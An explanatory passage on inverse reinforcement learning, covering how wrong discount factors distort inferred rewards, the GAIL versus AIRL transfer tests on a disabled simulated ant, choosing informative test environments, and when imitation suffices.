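Researchers in reinforcement learning commonly set the discount factor close to 1, as *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes, so that an agent gives weight to long-run rewards. This is reasonable when designing an agent, but when inferring a person's reward, it assumes a particular level of patience, and a wrong assumption changes the inferred reward.

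Changing the assumed discount factor can reverse the inferred preference. If the manager in the two-state engine example kept 30 percent of old engines, a researcher who assumed a discount factor of 0 would infer that keeping an old engine was worth 0.85 units less in the current period than replacing it. A researcher who assumed 0.9 would infer from the same choices that keeping it was worth 0.90 units more.

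An incorrect temperature does much less harm. Skalse and Abate show that it only multiplies the inferred reward by a positive number, so the ranking of policies stays the same. An incorrect discount factor has no such guarantee, however small the error. To see why, take any reward and add $\beta\sum_{x'}f(x'\mid x,a)h(x')-h(x)$, where $h$ assigns an arbitrary number to each state. The addition has no effect on behavior at the discount factor β. At a different discount factor β′, it has the same effect as a bonus of

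$$(\beta-\beta')\sum_{x'}f(x'\mid x,a)\,h(x')$$

If β is 0.90, β′ is 0.91 and $h$ is 1,000 in one state, an agent will treat reaching that state as a loss of 10 units. The data do not limit $h$, although a researcher's prior knowledge might.

Cao and colleagues' result lets researchers identify the reward from two experts with different discount factors, but only if they know both factors. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (Yao, Pan and colleagues, 2024) studies experts who share a reward but have different, unknown discount factors. More rewards fit the experts' behavior when the discount factors are unknown, so the paper's methods estimate a discount factor for each expert along with the shared reward.

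Using a discount factor that is known to be too low can also have a practical benefit. *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) divides the error in the learned behavior into two parts, one from estimating the reward with limited data and one from planning with the wrong discount factor. With few demonstrations, a lower discount factor can reduce the first part by more than it increases the second. An engineer could therefore get better performance from 0.8 even if the true value were 0.95. This would not be evidence that the expert is impatient, and the best value could change with more demonstrations.

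### Testing a reward in a changed environment

To distinguish between rewards that fit equally well, researchers need an environment in which those rewards imply different behavior. Fu and colleagues (2018) trained two methods on demonstrations by a simulated four-legged robot called the ant, then tested what each had learned on an ant with two disabled legs.

Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) and adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) both train a neural network to distinguish the agent's behavior from the expert's, while training the agent to make the two indistinguishable. GAIL's reward depends on how often the expert visits each state, and therefore on what a healthy body can do. According to Rawat and Rust, an ant using a policy learned with GAIL failed completely once two of its legs stopped working. AIRL, developed by Fu and colleagues, tries to separate the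 immediate reward from the value of reaching the next state. When Fu and colleagues trained the disabled ant with the immediate reward recovered by AIRL, it learned to crawl.

A test with healthy ants could not have shown how badly the GAIL policy would transfer. But the comparison is between a copied policy and a learned reward, so it does not show how an ant retrained with GAIL's reward would have done. AIRL's success in one simulated body is limited evidence that it will work elsewhere, and its theoretical guarantee requires deterministic transitions and a reward that depends only on the state. *f-IRL* (2020) later reran AIRL using Fu and colleagues' code for the ant and could not match the performance they had reported. It reported successful transfer with its own method, trained on 16 demonstrations.

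Researchers could score the ant because they had written its true reward, which was for moving forward. Nobody has a person's true reward, so with people the test has to be whether the learned reward predicts their choices in the new environment. Behavioral cloning, which copies the old policy, is a useful benchmark. If the learned reward predicts no better than that copy, the test gives no evidence that the reward captures anything more.

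Not every change of environment is informative. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give an example in which the expert's true reward is 1 per period in a good state and 0 in a bad state, while a wrong reward assigns −1 to the good state. In the first environment, actions don't affect the next state, so the expert would choose between the two actions at random under either reward. In the second, one action slightly increases the chance of remaining in the bad state.

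Knowing the expert's policies in these two environments exactly would determine the reward, apart from a constant. Real data might not be precise enough to do so. If the action raises the chance of remaining in the bad state by 1 percentage point, the expert will choose it there 49.8 percent of the time, while the wrong reward predicts 50.2 percent. It would take about 50,000 decisions in the bad state for that gap to be twice its standard error.

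In a third environment, an agent in the bad state can either stay there or move permanently to the good state. It has a 79 percent chance of moving in each period with the right reward, but a 4 percent chance with the wrong one, which loses it an average of 4.81 units of value out of a possible 16.2. (The paper's formula for this environment gives a loss of only about 1.1, apparently because of a misprint. The reported loss of 4.81 matches the environment described here.) A few dozen decisions in this environment would be more informative than thousands in the second.

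If demonstrations are hard to collect, the environments should be chosen carefully. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that first observes the expert in each available environment to form a rough estimate of the reward. It then repeatedly selects the environment where another demonstration should most reduce the remaining uncertainty. In experiments, it learned an equally transferable reward with up to five times fewer demonstrations than competing methods.

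The method requires a reward that is a weighted sum of known features, an expert who acts according to the assumed model, and control over the environment. A robotics laboratory can change the weight of an object or the friction of a surface, but economists usually have to wait for a policy to change or find a place with different rules, as Keane and Wolpin did with Texas. A randomized trial gives them more control, and the same reasoning could help them choose which version of a policy to try.

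### When imitation is enough

Some users of inverse reinforcement learning don't need to identify the reward. As Skalse and Abate acknowledge, an engineer who only wants to imitate an expert can use any reward that helps the agent do so. The discount factor and transitions can even be wrong if the resulting policy is right. If a warehouse robot will always work in the warehouse where it was trained, held-out demonstrations from that warehouse are an appropriate test.

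Small changes to the task may also be safe, because the economists' result about known additions to utility applies here. If the engineer adds a penalty of 2 units for each left turn, every reward that fits the original behavior implies the same new behavior, provided the transitions, discount factor and temperature stay the same. The penalty must be in the same units as the learned reward, so a mistake about the temperature would matter here.

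The defense does not apply when the agent moves to a different environment. Rawat and Rust give the example of a self-driving car that learns a reward in a city and then drives in the countryside, where traffic behaves differently. The defense also does not apply when a researcher wants to know what the expert values, even if the environment never changes. The researcher may recover a reward that reproduces a driver's every turn and still be wrong about whether the driver was trying to save time, save fuel or avoid hills.
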